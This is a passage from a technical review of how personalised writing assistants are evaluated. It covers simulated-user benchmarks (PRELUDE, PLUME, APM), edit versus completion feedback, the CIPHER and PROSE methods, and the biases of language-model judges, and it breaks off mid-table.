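The two comparison conditions test the benchmark itself. If the simulated user had made few edits to drafts from the assistant without learning, there would have been nothing to learn. If it had edited drafts from the oracle, which is told the latent preference, just as heavily, then knowing the preference would have been useless, either because GPT-4 could not write to it or because the simulated user's edits had little to do with it. In fact, telling the assistant the preference cut the editing from 241 tokens to 33 for a summary and from 156 to 9 for an email. Gao and colleagues conclude that their environments are sound, and they are right as far as the simulation is concerned.

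Because GPT-4 plays both the oracle and the user, a low edit cost for the oracle shows only that GPT-4 can write a text that GPT-4 accepts as matching a description. A person given the same description might reject that text, or accept the unadapted one. In a small check by Gao and colleagues, people with assigned preferences edited the oracle's drafts less than CIPHER's. This supports ranking the oracle ahead of CIPHER, but not the size of the gap between them.

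The amount of editing without learning is just as uncertain. A real user who receives a decent paragraph instead of bullet points may not think it worth 241 tokens of editing. If people edit less than GPT-4 does, the gap between the baseline and the oracle is smaller for them, and closing 37% of it saves less work than the table shows. The percentages are useful for comparing methods within PRELUDE, but not for predicting how much effort a real user would save.

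### What later work did with the benchmark

Gröner and Chiou simplified PRELUDE by giving each simulated user one fixed audience, which removed the need for retrieval. In their simulation, both adaptive methods beat the baseline after a single edit and did not improve further in later rounds, so the simulated users were very easy to learn from. This pattern did not hold with people.

Other work has varied how thoroughly the simulated user edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) used PRELUDE's two tasks but retrained the assistant's model, which PRELUDE had ruled out. Two of the researchers, Misra and Gao, had also helped create PRELUDE. Qwen 3 32B simulated two versions of the user. The "strong" user edits for every item in the latent preference, while the "weak" user edits for only some of the items each time, as a person in a hurry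 might. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each version, trained a small Llama model on them, and tested it over 200 rounds, always with the strong user.

The choice of simulated user affected which training method looked better. The untrained model's summaries needed about 0.95 edited tokens per token of draft. Training the model to reproduce the user's revisions reduced this to 0.54 with the strong user but only to 0.93 with the weak one. Training it instead to prefer each revision over the draft gave 1.08 with the strong user and 0.83 with the weak one, though the weak user's results varied too much between runs to be sure which method was better. Combining the two training objectives worked better on summaries than either alone, giving 0.21 with the strong user and 0.36 with the weak one.

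Misra and colleagues then replaced Qwen with Llama 3.3 70B as the user during testing. The best method stayed the same in three of the four combinations of task and training user, which is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on one model. Llama also edited every method's drafts less than Qwen had. The assistant was a Llama model too, so shared habits could be the reason, but Llama may also edit less than Qwen whatever the draft. As evidence that a simulated user is realistic, the paper cites the checks in the original PRELUDE study, which concerned GPT-4. It leaves a study with real people for future work.

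*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses PRELUDE's document sources without its simulated editor. It combines 225 writing tasks from those sources with PLUME's lists of preferences to test whether researchers can control style through a model's internal activity. Because it gives the model the preferences directly, it doesn't need a user whose edits would reveal them.

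PLUME dropped editing because the draft can influence the revision. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the example of summarising an encyclopedia article about hot dogs. The assistant has wrongly inferred that the user likes a question-and-answer format, so it writes the summary that way. The simulated user, whose only preference is for writing suited to young children, rejects the summary and edits it. The revision calls the hot dog "a yummy snack" and uses simpler words throughout, but it keeps all four questions. Without a draft, the same simulated user writes two plain paragraphs with no questions. An assistant that learns from the edited version will therefore take the questions as evidence that the user likes that format.

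## Having the simulated user write its own version

The PLUME benchmark (Aroca-Ouellette et al.) avoids this problem by never showing the assistant's draft to the simulated user. GPT-4o, acting as the user, receives an article or a set of notes and the user's latent preference, and writes its own summary or email. The assistant does the same task separately, using what it has inferred about the user so far. It compares its text with the user's and updates the inferred preference for the next task. A judge then scores the assistant's text component by component.

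This simulated user is simpler than PRELUDE's. It has no yes-or-no check, only a prompt that tells GPT-4o to act as an experienced writer and "heavily emphasize" the listed preferences. The assistant writes under the same instructions, with the inferred preference in place of the latent one. When the assistant also runs on GPT-4o, the oracle is therefore identical to the simulated user, with the same model, prompt and preference. Its score of 1.83 out of 2 is then also an estimate of how well the user's completions follow the user's own preferences.

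The simulated user never sees the assistant's text, so its completions don't depend on which assistant is being tested. A researcher could collect them once and reuse them for every new method. Edits can't be reused this way because each one responds to a particular draft. Reuse would help most in studies with people, where a few hundred completions from real participants could serve many later experiments, although someone would still have to judge each new assistant's writing.

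### The argument over edits and completions

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object to having the user edit a draft because the draft shapes what the user writes, a yes-or-no check treats a fair match like a full one, and an accepted draft gives the assistant nothing to learn from. A researcher could weaken the last two objections by having the simulated user edit whenever any component is missing, but real users won't be so thorough. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-drafted notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' average share of changed words ranged from 2% to 69%, so the amount of editing probably reflects a person's habits as well as the quality of the draft.

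The harm from the draft's influence depends on how the assistant uses the edit. In the hot-dog example, an assistant that treats the revision as a sample of what the user wants will infer that the user likes questions. CIPHER instead compares the draft with the revision. The questions appear in both, so the comparison gives no evidence that the user likes them or would rather do without them.

Misra and colleagues analyse this mathematically. They assume that a user is more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. Let γ be the smallest probability that the user turns a draft into the ideal text, however bad the draft. Then

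distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

where the distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the texts, taken as a probability distribution, are from those of an ideal assistant. If γ is 1, the user always produces the ideal text and the draft has no influence, as with a perfect completion. If γ is 0.1, the formula guarantees a reduction of only 10%, and an assistant trained to reproduce the revisions may inherit most of the draft's faults. Training the assistant to prefer each revision over its draft avoids this, because the revision only has to be better than the draft, not ideal. The guarantee for that method doesn't involve γ, although it does require training data that cover a wide enough range of texts. Partial edits are therefore usable, provided that the assistant treats them as comparisons.

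There is good evidence that people stay close to a draft. Gröner and Chiou found that participants often cut parts of a summary without rephrasing anything. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with inline AI suggestions shifted from coming up with ideas to evaluating the model's. In a hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. However, light editing isn't always a sign of undue influence, because a good draft needs fewer changes. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers edited AI-generated abstracts substantially less than human-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability.

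Edits have the advantage that users of writing assistants already make them. Misra and colleagues point out that these users, unlike paid annotators, want a good result for their own purposes. Each edit also gives the assistant a text to imitate, a comparison between two texts and a measure of how much work its draft caused the user. A completion cannot provide this measure, because the user has done all the work.

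Writing from scratch can take considerable work. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to write audio descriptions, which narrate what happens in a video for blind viewers. On the easier videos, participants took an average of 38 minutes starting from nothing, 30 editing a weak AI draft and 14 editing a good one. Describing a video involves much more than style, so the savings for an email may be different. Most participants (23 of 30) preferred to work with AI drafts, even though the existing wording sometimes influenced their edits and they missed some subtle errors. Gröner and Chiou likewise expect that making people write from scratch would worsen the experience of using an assistant.

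A product could instead use what people have already written, such as their sent emails. But an old email comes without the notes an assistant would need to attempt the same task. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, solved this by having a language model summarise each text and then asking other models to write from the summary in the author's style. This turns an old text into something close to a completion without requiring any extra work from its author.

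Even a free completion records how someone writes, not what they would accept from an assistant. Baumler and colleagues' participants accepted texts that differed measurably from their own writing, and some people may want an assistant because they dislike how they write. PLUME cannot detect differences between how people write and what they would accept, because the same list of preferences determines both what the simulated user writes and what counts as a good result.

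### How PROSE learns from completions

PROSE, the method that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built PLUME to test, works as follows.

1. **Retrieve.** PROSE finds up to three earlier completions that are relevant to the new task, and a language model merges the preferences inferred from them into one description.
2. **Draft.** The assistant writes its own text from this description.
3. **Revise the description.** The model compares the draft with the user's completion and changes the description so that the next draft will be closer. The prompt asks for as few changes as possible and forbids softening the existing preferences.
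4. **Repeat.** The assistant writes a new draft from the revised description and compares again. It stops when the draft matches the completion, when the description no longer changes, or after five revisions.
5. **Verify.** The model splits all versions of the description into components and rates how strongly the relevant completions support each one, from −2 to +2. PROSE drops any component whose average rating is below a threshold, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues set separately for each model.

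The user writes only one text per task, however many drafts the assistant makes. But PROSE takes more computation, using about six times as many tokens as a version with a single revision and no verification.

In one published example, the user's latent preference was for a podcast with a question-and-answer structure, archaic language and personifications. PROSE's first revision of its preference description specified a poetic, narrative style with archaic language. The second added the podcast format, and by the fourth the description also included personified metaphors. The question-and-answer structure appeared only as advice to engage the audience with questions. By the fifth revision, PROSE had also added episode titles "evoking transformation and mystery", which are not in the latent preference.

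Verification is meant to remove such additions, but it can also discard something correct. In another example, PROSE inferred that a user wanted rhetorical questions "sparingly". The user did want them, but used them often. The completions therefore contradicted "sparingly", and PROSE dropped the whole component.

### Results on PLUME

PLUME has five simulated users for summaries and four for emails, with five completions each. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds and four assistant models: a small and a large version of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each method's average therefore covers 900 texts but only nine lists of preferences.

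They also express each score as a share of the gap between no preference and the oracle, much like the shares given above for PRELUDE:

position = (score − (−1.00)) / (1.83 − (−1.00)) = (score + 1.00) / 2.83

| Method | Component-match score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER-5 | 0.09 | 39% |
| CIPHER-1 | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE, one revision, no verification | 0.74 | 61% |
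| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| In-context learning | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE with in-context learning | 1.49 | 88% |
| Oracle | 1.83 | 100% |

CIPHER-1 closed 40% of the gap (1.14 / 2.83) and PROSE closed 73% (2.07 / 2.83). The 33% improvement that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report is the difference between these two figures in percentage points. In relative terms, PROSE closed about 1.8 times as much of the gap as CIPHER-1.

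Most of this gain came from better prompts. With one revision and no verification, PROSE works essentially like CIPHER but with its own prompts, and it scores 21 points higher. Repeated revision and verification, the two ideas that distinguish PROSE, add the other 12 points. CIPHER may also have been at a disadvantage because it was designed for edits, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had to adapt it to completions.

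They also tested PROSE with parts removed. When the model described the user from the completion alone, the assistant scored 0.65. Adding one draft for comparison raised this to 0.76, so most of what PROSE learned was visible in the completion. Allowing several revisions raised the score to 0.98, and writing a new draft after each revision raised it to 1.07. Removing verification from the full method gave 1.02. With standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07, only the increase from 0.76 to 0.98 is clearly larger than chance variation.

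PROSE's descriptions were hardly more accurate than CIPHER's, even though they led to much better texts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge gave PROSE's descriptions 1.49 for similarity to the latent preference and CIPHER-5's 1.46. The latent preferences, which the oracle used, scored 3.87. Length may explain the discrepancy. With GPT-4o as the assistant, PROSE's descriptions averaged roughly 450 to 530 characters, compared with about 120 for the latent preferences and 60 to 70 for CIPHER-1's descriptions. A long description can contain most of the right components along with several wrong ones, which may lower its similarity score without harming the text much. The results therefore support the claim that PROSE gives an assistant more useful instructions, but they give less support to the claim that it identifies preferences more precisely.

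### Why in-context learning does so well

In-context learning, which puts earlier completions into the prompt and asks for a text in the same style, beat PROSE by 11 points on average. The advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o the two methods were about level, but with the small Qwen model PROSE scored 0.67, against slightly over 1.4 for in-context learning. The small model could write in the required styles, since it scored 1.85 when the researchers told it the latent preference. But it had difficulty putting a style into words, which in-context learning doesn't require.

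One hypothesis is that a language model's completions are unusually easy to copy. When told to emphasise four features heavily, GPT-4o probably includes all four in nearly every text, so any three examples show the same pattern and the assistant only has to continue it. Gröner and Chiou found that GPT-4o's writing as a simulated user was "more extreme and more consistent" than their participants' writing.

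Wang and colleagues' results with real authors fit this hypothesis. They gave six models five texts by each of 400 people and used trained classifiers to check whether the imitations appeared to be by the same author as the original. The classifiers were right about 88 to 91% of the time on human writing. They accepted 96% of GPT-4o's emails when the model had seen examples and 85% when it had seen none. For blog posts, the examples raised the figure from 8% to only 19%. Giving the models ten examples instead of two made little difference. These figures measure resemblance to an author, while PLUME's scores measure agreement with a list of preferences, so the two cannot be compared directly.

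Another possible explanation is that the preferences are conspicuous. PLUME's lists ask for things like words in capitals, ampersands and rhyme, which an assistant could copy easily whoever had written the examples. A researcher could test this by asking people to write completions for the same lists. If in-context learning did just as well with these, the conspicuous preferences would be the more likely cause, but if it did much worse, the more likely cause would be the regularity of GPT-4o's writing.

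A regular style does not seem to be enough for in-context learning when the examples come from edits. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' rerun of PRELUDE, where GPT-4o edited drafts, in-context learning scored −0.71 on summaries and 0.87 on emails, almost the same as an assistant with no preference. This suggests that completions make much better examples than edited drafts, but the two benchmarks also use different preferences, which could explain the contrast.

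If the hypothesis is right, PLUME overstates how well in-context learning would work for real people, and in-context learning's lead over PROSE might shrink or disappear. PROSE also has advantages that the score doesn't measure. Its description is about a tenth as long as the examples in the prompt, and the user can read and correct it. An assistant can also use both methods together, which with GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than in-context learning alone.

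### Choosing between edits, completions and judgements

The choice depends mainly on what the researcher wants to find out. The table applies to both simulated and real users, except where it mentions people.

| Aim | Collect | Why | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much work an assistant saves | Edits | They record the changes a user makes to a draft | People may leave a poor draft alone, and a simulated user may rewrite a good one |
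| Improve an assistant that people already use | Edits | People make them anyway | The revision keeps parts of the draft that the user didn't choose |
| Test whether a method can infer a preference | Completions | The draft has no influence, and every task provides evidence | People rarely want to write a text they could ask an assistant for |
| Compare many assistants using the same feedback | Completions | They don't depend on any assistant's draft | They contain no reaction to what the assistants write |
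| Find out which of two finished texts a user prefers | Judgements | They answer the question directly and take people little effort | A choice alone doesn't show what to change |

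## Scoring the result and the biases of language-model judges

Whether the simulated user edits, writes or chooses, the researcher needs a number to compare assistants by. Some measures score the text that the assistant wrote, and others score its description of the user. PRELUDE and PLUME rely mainly on these five:

| Measure | What it compares | Scale | Judge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | The assistant's text and the user's | From 0 up, lower is better | No |
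| Normalised edit distance | The same | 0 to 1, lower is better | No |
| BERTScore | Two texts, or two preference descriptions | 1 for identical texts, higher is better | No |
| Preference similarity | Inferred preference and latent preference | 0 to 4 | Yes |
| Component match (PPCM) | The assistant's text and each component of the latent preference | −2 to +2 | Yes |

Edit distance counts the user's changes when the user edits a draft, but when the user writes a separate text, as in PLUME, it counts every difference in wording, including differences unrelated to style.

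BERTScore compares texts by meaning. A small language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. For each token in one text, the method finds the most similar token in the other by cosine similarity, then averages these best matches. Doing this in both directions gives two averages, *P* and *R*, and the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Replacing "short" with "brief" counts as one full edit but should hardly change the BERTScore.

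Gao and colleagues used BERTScore to decide whether an inferred preference was correct. A description counts as correct if it is closer to the true list of preferences than to any other list for the same task, so one with half the components can score the same as a perfect one. This measure can also disagree with edit distance. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran PRELUDE's email task, CIPHER-1 reduced the average edit distance from 48 tokens to 12, but its descriptions were correct only 3% of the time. An empty description was correct 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance with four lists.

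To measure preference similarity, a judge compares how the inferred and latent preferences would affect someone's writing. It then picks one of five answers, from "not at all similar" (0) to "extremely similar" (4).

The PLUME scores given earlier are averages, called per preference-component match (PPCM). The judge reads the assistant's text and one component, such as "include a simile", and looks for relevant excerpts before it picks a rating.

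The judge never sees the article or notes that the text is based on, so inventing facts does not lower the assistant's score. PPCM also does not penalise features that the user never asked for, unless they conflict with a component.

### A short text scored by hand

The list built earlier for summaries of paper abstracts was *tweet style, opens with a question, comparison from cooking, ends by hinting at the result*. Suppose the abstract reports a study of naps and memory. In this invented example, the user writes:

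*Do naps help you learn? New facts may need to rest, like dough. Guess who remembered more.*

An assistant that has inferred most of the preference writes draft A:

*Can a nap save your memory? Like dough, facts need rest. Nappers recalled 20% more.*

An assistant that has inferred nothing writes draft B:

*Naps help you learn new facts. Nappers remembered more.*

Turning draft A into the user's text takes at least 15 word edits, ignoring punctuation and capitals. Dividing by the length of the longer text, 17 words, gives a normalised distance of 0.88. Draft B needs only 9 edits, which gives 0.53. The assistant that learned nothing wrote draft B, so it scores better on both raw and normalised edit distance.

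PPCM reverses the order. Draft A is short and lively but has no hashtag or other obvious mark of a tweet, so it might get +1 for tweet style. It gets +2 for the question, +2 for the dough and −2 for giving away the result:

(1 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 4 = 0.75

Draft B might get 0 for tweet style and −2 for each of the other components, for an average of −1.5. The −2 for having no comparison from cooking is debatable, because the prompt doesn't specify whether a text without one contradicts the preference (−2) or merely doesn't exhibit it (0). A 0 would raise the average to −1. PLUME's average of −1.00 for assistants with no information suggests that its judge often scores a missing feature as a contradiction.

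Preference similarity measures how closely an assistant's description of the user's preference matches the latent preference, and doesn't depend on the drafts. If the first assistant had described the user as wanting "short, catchy posts that start with a question and use food metaphors", a judge might have rated this "very similar" to the latent preference, which scores 3.

The same reversal occurs with real output. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the hot-dog article twice as a haiku and once as a single sentence. The first haiku was 17 tokens away from the second and 16 from the sentence, and it was still closer to the sentence after normalising (0.76 against 0.85). BERTScore rated the two haikus as the most similar pair, at 0.27 against 0.20 and 0.10 for the other pairs. The PPCM judge, asked whether each text was a haiku, gave +2 to both haikus and −2 to the sentence.

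### Testing the measures against each other

To find out how often a measure goes wrong, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues created assistants that knew different amounts about the user. For each list of preferences, they gave an assistant every possible subset of the components, from none to all, so a list of four produced 16 subsets. The assistants completed their tasks with five random seeds each, and the researchers scored both the subset, as a description of the latent preference, and the resulting text.

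They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two scores,

ρ = Cov(*P*, *G*) / (σ_P σ_G)

where *P* is the quality of the preference description, *G* is the quality of the text, and σ_P and σ_G are their standard deviations. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. An assistant that knows more of the preference should write a better text, so a good measure of the text should correlate strongly with preference similarity. For edit distance the correlation should be negative, because a lower distance is better.

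| Correlation of preference similarity with | PRELUDE | PRELUDE without editing | PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| Normalised edit distance | −0.42 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| PPCM | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

On PLUME, edit distance is almost unrelated to how much of the preference the assistant knew. Their squared correlation, the share of variation that two measures have in common, is about 1%, compared with 53% for PPCM.

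The middle column helps to explain why. In this version of PRELUDE, the simulated user wrote from the original article or notes instead of editing the draft, and the correlation with edit distance fell by half. Two texts written separately differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the preference, while a revision keeps much of the draft's wording. The result for PLUME is therefore a good reason not to use edit distance on completions, but little reason to avoid using it to measure how much work a user puts into editing.

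Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues write that preference similarity and PPCM give the highest correlation in every situation. Their full results support this for PLUME but not for PRELUDE, where PPCM's correlation was 0.48 with the BERTScore between the two descriptions and 0.42 with preference similarity. They did not include BERTScore between texts in this test, so the haikus are the only evidence of how well it works.

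### What two judged measures can prove

GPT-4o produces both of the measures that correlate at 0.73. If it makes the same mistake in both, the correlation goes up even though both scores are wrong. For example, one of PLUME's components is to use semicolons when possible. A judge that ignored semicolons would rate a description that doesn't mention them as nearly complete and a text without them as nearly perfect, so the two scores would agree.

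The full results partly answer this worry. The number of characters in the description, which can be counted without a judge, correlated with PPCM at 0.71. Each description in this test was a subset of the true components, so a longer description contained more of the preference. PPCM therefore rises with how much of the preference the assistant knows, and this result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's assessment of the descriptions.

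But the same result makes preference similarity less impressive, since it did hardly better than counting characters. The test also did not include the harder case of descriptions that assistants infer themselves, which contain wrong components and use different words for the right ones.

PPCM's own scores still depend on GPT-4o. When neither side of the comparison used a judge, the strongest correlation on PLUME was −0.39, between normalised edit distance and the length of the description. The test also favours PPCM, because the researchers withheld from the assistants the same components that PPCM scores. The test shows that PPCM responds to the features it is supposed to measure, but it can't show that a user would care about them to the same degree.

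As a judge, GPT-4o might also have favoured its own writing. The oracle's scores show no sign of this, as they were between 1.81 and 1.85 for all four assistant models, with GPT-4o in the middle. But scores this close to the maximum of 2 leave little room for favouritism to show. In a small check, 16 people also preferred the texts from PROSE with in-context learning to CIPHER's, which matches the ranking by PPCM.

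### Judges that give one overall score

PPCM requires a list of components, so a researcher who has only a persona or a person's history may instead ask a judge for one overall rating of how well a text suits the user. Spohn and colleagues tested such ratings on assistants that had no information about any user and so could not have personalised anything.

Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts three times: without special instructions, with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and with an instruction to be warm. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B answered the same prompts without special instructions. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated the general quality of each response and how personalised it was. It rated personalisation three times: with no description of the user, with a randomly chosen profile of traits, and with a demographic persona.

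| Assistant | Quality | Personalised, no user described | Personalised, trait profile | Personalised, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| 27B, pretends to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

A rating that measured only adaptation to the user would be the same in all four rows. But pretending to know the user more than doubled the rating, from 0.81 to 1.78, when the judge rated against a persona. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Spohn and colleagues give the scale as 1 to 10 and do not explain how an average could be 0.81. With a trait profile, the increase was only 13%. The largest increase, from 1.90 to 8.89, matters least, because a judge with no description of the user has little to go on except the tone.

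The text that pretended to know the user received a higher personalisation rating than the ordinary text but a lower quality rating. Quality therefore cannot explain the higher personalisation rating, although Spohn and colleagues present this result for the persona as an example of judges confusing personalisation with general quality. The judge seems to have rewarded the signs of familiarity themselves.

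The comparison between the two models is better evidence that the judge confuses personalisation with quality. The smaller model's responses scored 38% lower on quality and 16 to 30% lower on personalisation, although neither model had adapted to anyone. The judge may have been right to rate the larger model higher, since most users probably prefer a better answer, but the higher rating isn't evidence that the larger model had learned something about the user.

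Running all the assistants on the same model removes most of the difference in quality, but an assistant can still score higher by adopting a familiar tone. A researcher can measure this effect by including an assistant that only pretends to know the user, as Spohn and colleagues did.

### Randomising which user wants which style

Spohn and colleagues built the Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark to avoid both biases. They first replaced the overall rating with narrow ones. The judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly a text shows one style, such as "casual", "elaborate" or "persuasive". They chose ten styles for which neither end of the scale is better than the other.

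To test which models could apply such a scale consistently, the study also had each candidate judge rate the same responses twice, once for following a style and once for avoiding it. The two ratings should add up to about 11, and a judge that gives high ratings for both is unreliable. Researchers could run this check on any judge, since it requires no human ratings.

Even a consistent judge may rate most texts as elaborate, so an assistant that always writes elaborately would score well with users who like that style. APM therefore randomises which users like it. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their prompts, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. A hidden table links these traits to preferences, and APM draws a new table for each of ten evaluations. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one evaluation and answers that are not casual in the next.

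Formally, *a*ᵢ is 1 if the user shows trait *i*, −1 if the user shows its opposite, and 0 otherwise. The entry *C*ⱼᵢ of the hidden table gives the effect of trait *i* on the preference for style *j*. The user's preference for style *j* is then

*p*ⱼ = Σᵢ *C*ⱼᵢ *a*ᵢ

and the reward for a text *y* is

*r* = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *J*ⱼ(*y*)

where *J*ⱼ(*y*) is the judge's rating of the text for style *j*. A negative preference means that the user wants the style avoided, so a high rating then lowers the reward.

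**Theorem.** Let *y*₀ be a text from an assistant that ignores the user's history. If every entry of *C* averages zero over the random draws, and *C* is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and *y*₀, then the expected reward is zero for any judge.

**Proof.** Writing out the reward and taking the expectation of each term gives

E[*r*] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[*C*ⱼᵢ · *a*ᵢ · *J*ⱼ(*y*₀)]

Because *C* is independent of the other two factors, each term splits into a product:

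E[*r*] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[*C*ⱼᵢ] · E[*a*ᵢ · *J*ⱼ(*y*₀)]

The first factor is always zero, so the sum is zero. Any bias of the judge is in the second factor, where it has no effect. ∎

An example with one style and two signs shows the cancellation. Suppose that all users share one trait, and that *C* is equally likely to be +1 (they want casual answers) or −1 (they want the opposite). An assistant that ignores the history writes a text that the judge rates 8 for casualness. Its reward is 8 when *C* is +1 and −8 when *C* is −1, so the average is 0. If the judge overrates casualness by two points, the rewards become 10 and −10, and the average is still 0.

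Suppose an assistant has learned which sign applies. It writes a text rated 8 when users want casual answers and one rated 3 when they don't, so its average reward is (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5. If the judge overrates both texts by a point, the average is still (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5.

The theorem does not cover assistants that adapt, and for them some bias can remain. In the same example, let *q* be the probability that the assistant picks the right direction, and let *J*₊ and *J*₋ be the ratings of its casual and its formal text. The average reward works out to

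(2*q* − 1) · (*J*₊ − *J*₋) / 2

An error that affects both ratings equally cancels out, but a judge's preference for exaggerated style doesn't. An assistant that always picks the right direction but writes with restraint might get ratings of 6 and 5, for a score of 0.5. One that picks the right direction only three times in four but writes emphatically might get ratings of 8 and 3, for a score of 1.25. APM's zero point is therefore dependable, but its ranking of adaptive assistants also depends on how strongly they express a style.

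The experiments supported the zero point. When Spohn and colleagues compared an assistant that never adapts with another sample of its own output, it won about as often as it lost (a win-to-loss ratio of 1.01 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 on Qwen-3.5-27B). The zero holds only on average over many tables, so in a single evaluation, an assistant that writes elaborately by default will do well if the draw happens to favour elaborate answers.

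Routing, the most successful method Spohn and colleagues tested, uses a small classifier that reads the user's earlier prompts and selects one style instruction for the assistant. On Qwen, it won 1.79 comparisons for every one it lost to the assistant that never adapts. An oracle given the user's strongest preference reached 2.88, so it still lost about a quarter of the comparisons that weren't ties. They point out that some prompts, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and that a text written without adaptation sometimes suits the user by chance.

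They also applied the randomisation to the four sets of responses in the table above, reversing each of the judge's style ratings with probability one half. All four averages then fell between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5. This confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence of the judge's quality, because random reversal would also bring the average of meaningless ratings close to the midpoint.

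### What the randomisation gives up

APM deliberately makes the link between its users' traits and preferences random. Real people who write terse prompts may well want terse answers, and a good assistant would use that, but in APM knowing this doesn't help on average. The random link helps catch assistants that rely on stereotypes, but it also means that an assistant gets no credit for knowing what real people tend to want.

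APM also tests a different kind of learning than PRELUDE and PLUME do. The user's history contains only prompts, with no edits, completions or reactions to an answer. Since the hidden table is arbitrary, the assistant can't work out what the user wants from the prompts alone. It has to learn what each trait implies from the scores that other simulated users (4,000 in the standard setup) give during training. Success in APM is therefore evidence that a method can apply a rule learned from one set of users to another, but not that it can learn from one person's edits.

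Spohn and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model wrote the histories and that researchers must choose the styles in advance, so a preference outside the ten used has no effect on the score. They note that a reward of zero does not indicate whether the text is good. They therefore tested general abilities separately and found that routing lowered Qwen's accuracy on a test of age bias by 14 percentage points.

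### Criteria learned from a user's own writing

Another approach keeps real people's texts and tries to improve the judge. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, used Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines written by several thousand people. They test whether a judge given a person's earlier texts rates that person's real text above a machine's attempt at the same task. This assumes that people would prefer their own writing, which Baumler and colleagues' participants did not always do, but it provides a standard that no language model produced.

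Qwen3-235B, used as a plain judge, did not pass the test reliably. It received the user's history and rated each text from 1 to 5. Its ratings were reasonable for the reviews. For the Reddit posts, it rated some generic machine-written text above the user's own, and for the headlines its ratings followed no clear pattern.

Their alternative, PARL, trains a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write criteria for each user:

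1. The model reads up to ten of the user's latest texts and proposes ten yes-or-no criteria.
2. PARL discards any criterion that the user's earlier texts do not consistently satisfy.
3. During training, a judge applies the remaining criteria to another text by the user and to machine-written versions of it. The model earns a higher reward the further the user's text scores above the others.

The central part of the reward is

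Γ = ∏ σ(κ · (*S*_user − *S*_machine))

where *S* is the average score on the criteria, κ is a constant, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. The product runs over all the machine-written versions. If one of them scores as high as the user's text, its factor is only ½, so good criteria have to separate the user from every imitation.

A text passed the evaluation only if it satisfied all of the user's criteria. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed. "Best imitation" is the highest result among the personalised methods in the main comparison. The trained criteria come from PARL-A, one of two similar versions.

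| Criteria | Text | Reviews | Posts | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | User's own | 93.1 | 89.2 | 80.4 |
| | Generic | 54.8 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| | Best imitation | 93.0 | 89.9 | 81.6 |
| Trained | User's own | 93.1 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| | Generic | 27.2 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| | Best imitation | 90.5 | 77.0 | 81.4 |

The trained criteria rank the user's own text first in all three tasks. They reject generic text much more often than the untrained criteria do, but the user's own text leads the best imitation by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The trained and untrained results also cover different groups of users, because the model produced usable criteria for only 49 to 75% of users before training and at least 99% after.

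A good judge needs questions that are narrow and that an imitation might fail. The untrained criteria were narrow, but they could not separate the user's text from the best imitation. When Qiu and colleagues trained the model only to write criteria that the user's text satisfied, nearly everything passed, and on the reviews even generic text scored 100%.

Five of the evaluated methods also supplied the machine-written texts used to train PARL, so it might have learned to recognise those five. Results for methods left out of training suggest that it learned more than this. The best of these, NextQuill, passed 86.7% of the time on reviews and 73.7% on posts, less often than the users' own texts. However, all the methods ran on the same language model, so the criteria may partly detect features of that model's writing.

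Qiu and colleagues never compared a user's text with another person's. In their published example, the criteria for one reviewer include casual language with contractions and loosely connected sentences, which would fit many people who review films online. Such criteria could separate human writing from machine writing without capturing anything specific to this reviewer. The user's earlier texts did help, as the lead over the best imitation on reviews rose from −1.8 points with none to 2.6 with ten. But ten reviews by somebody else might have helped just as much. Applying one reviewer's criteria to another's review of the same film would test this.

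## Comparing simulated editors with people on the same writing task

Edit distance, PPCM and the other scores compare texts with each other or with a written preference, so they cannot show whether a simulated user edits a draft the way a person would. Testing that requires giving people the same kind of task. Few researchers have done so, and in most of these studies the people followed an assigned preference.

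| Study | People | Task | Preference | Did an assistant learn from them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, choosing | 7 | Pick the better summary in 15 pairs per comparison | Assigned | No |
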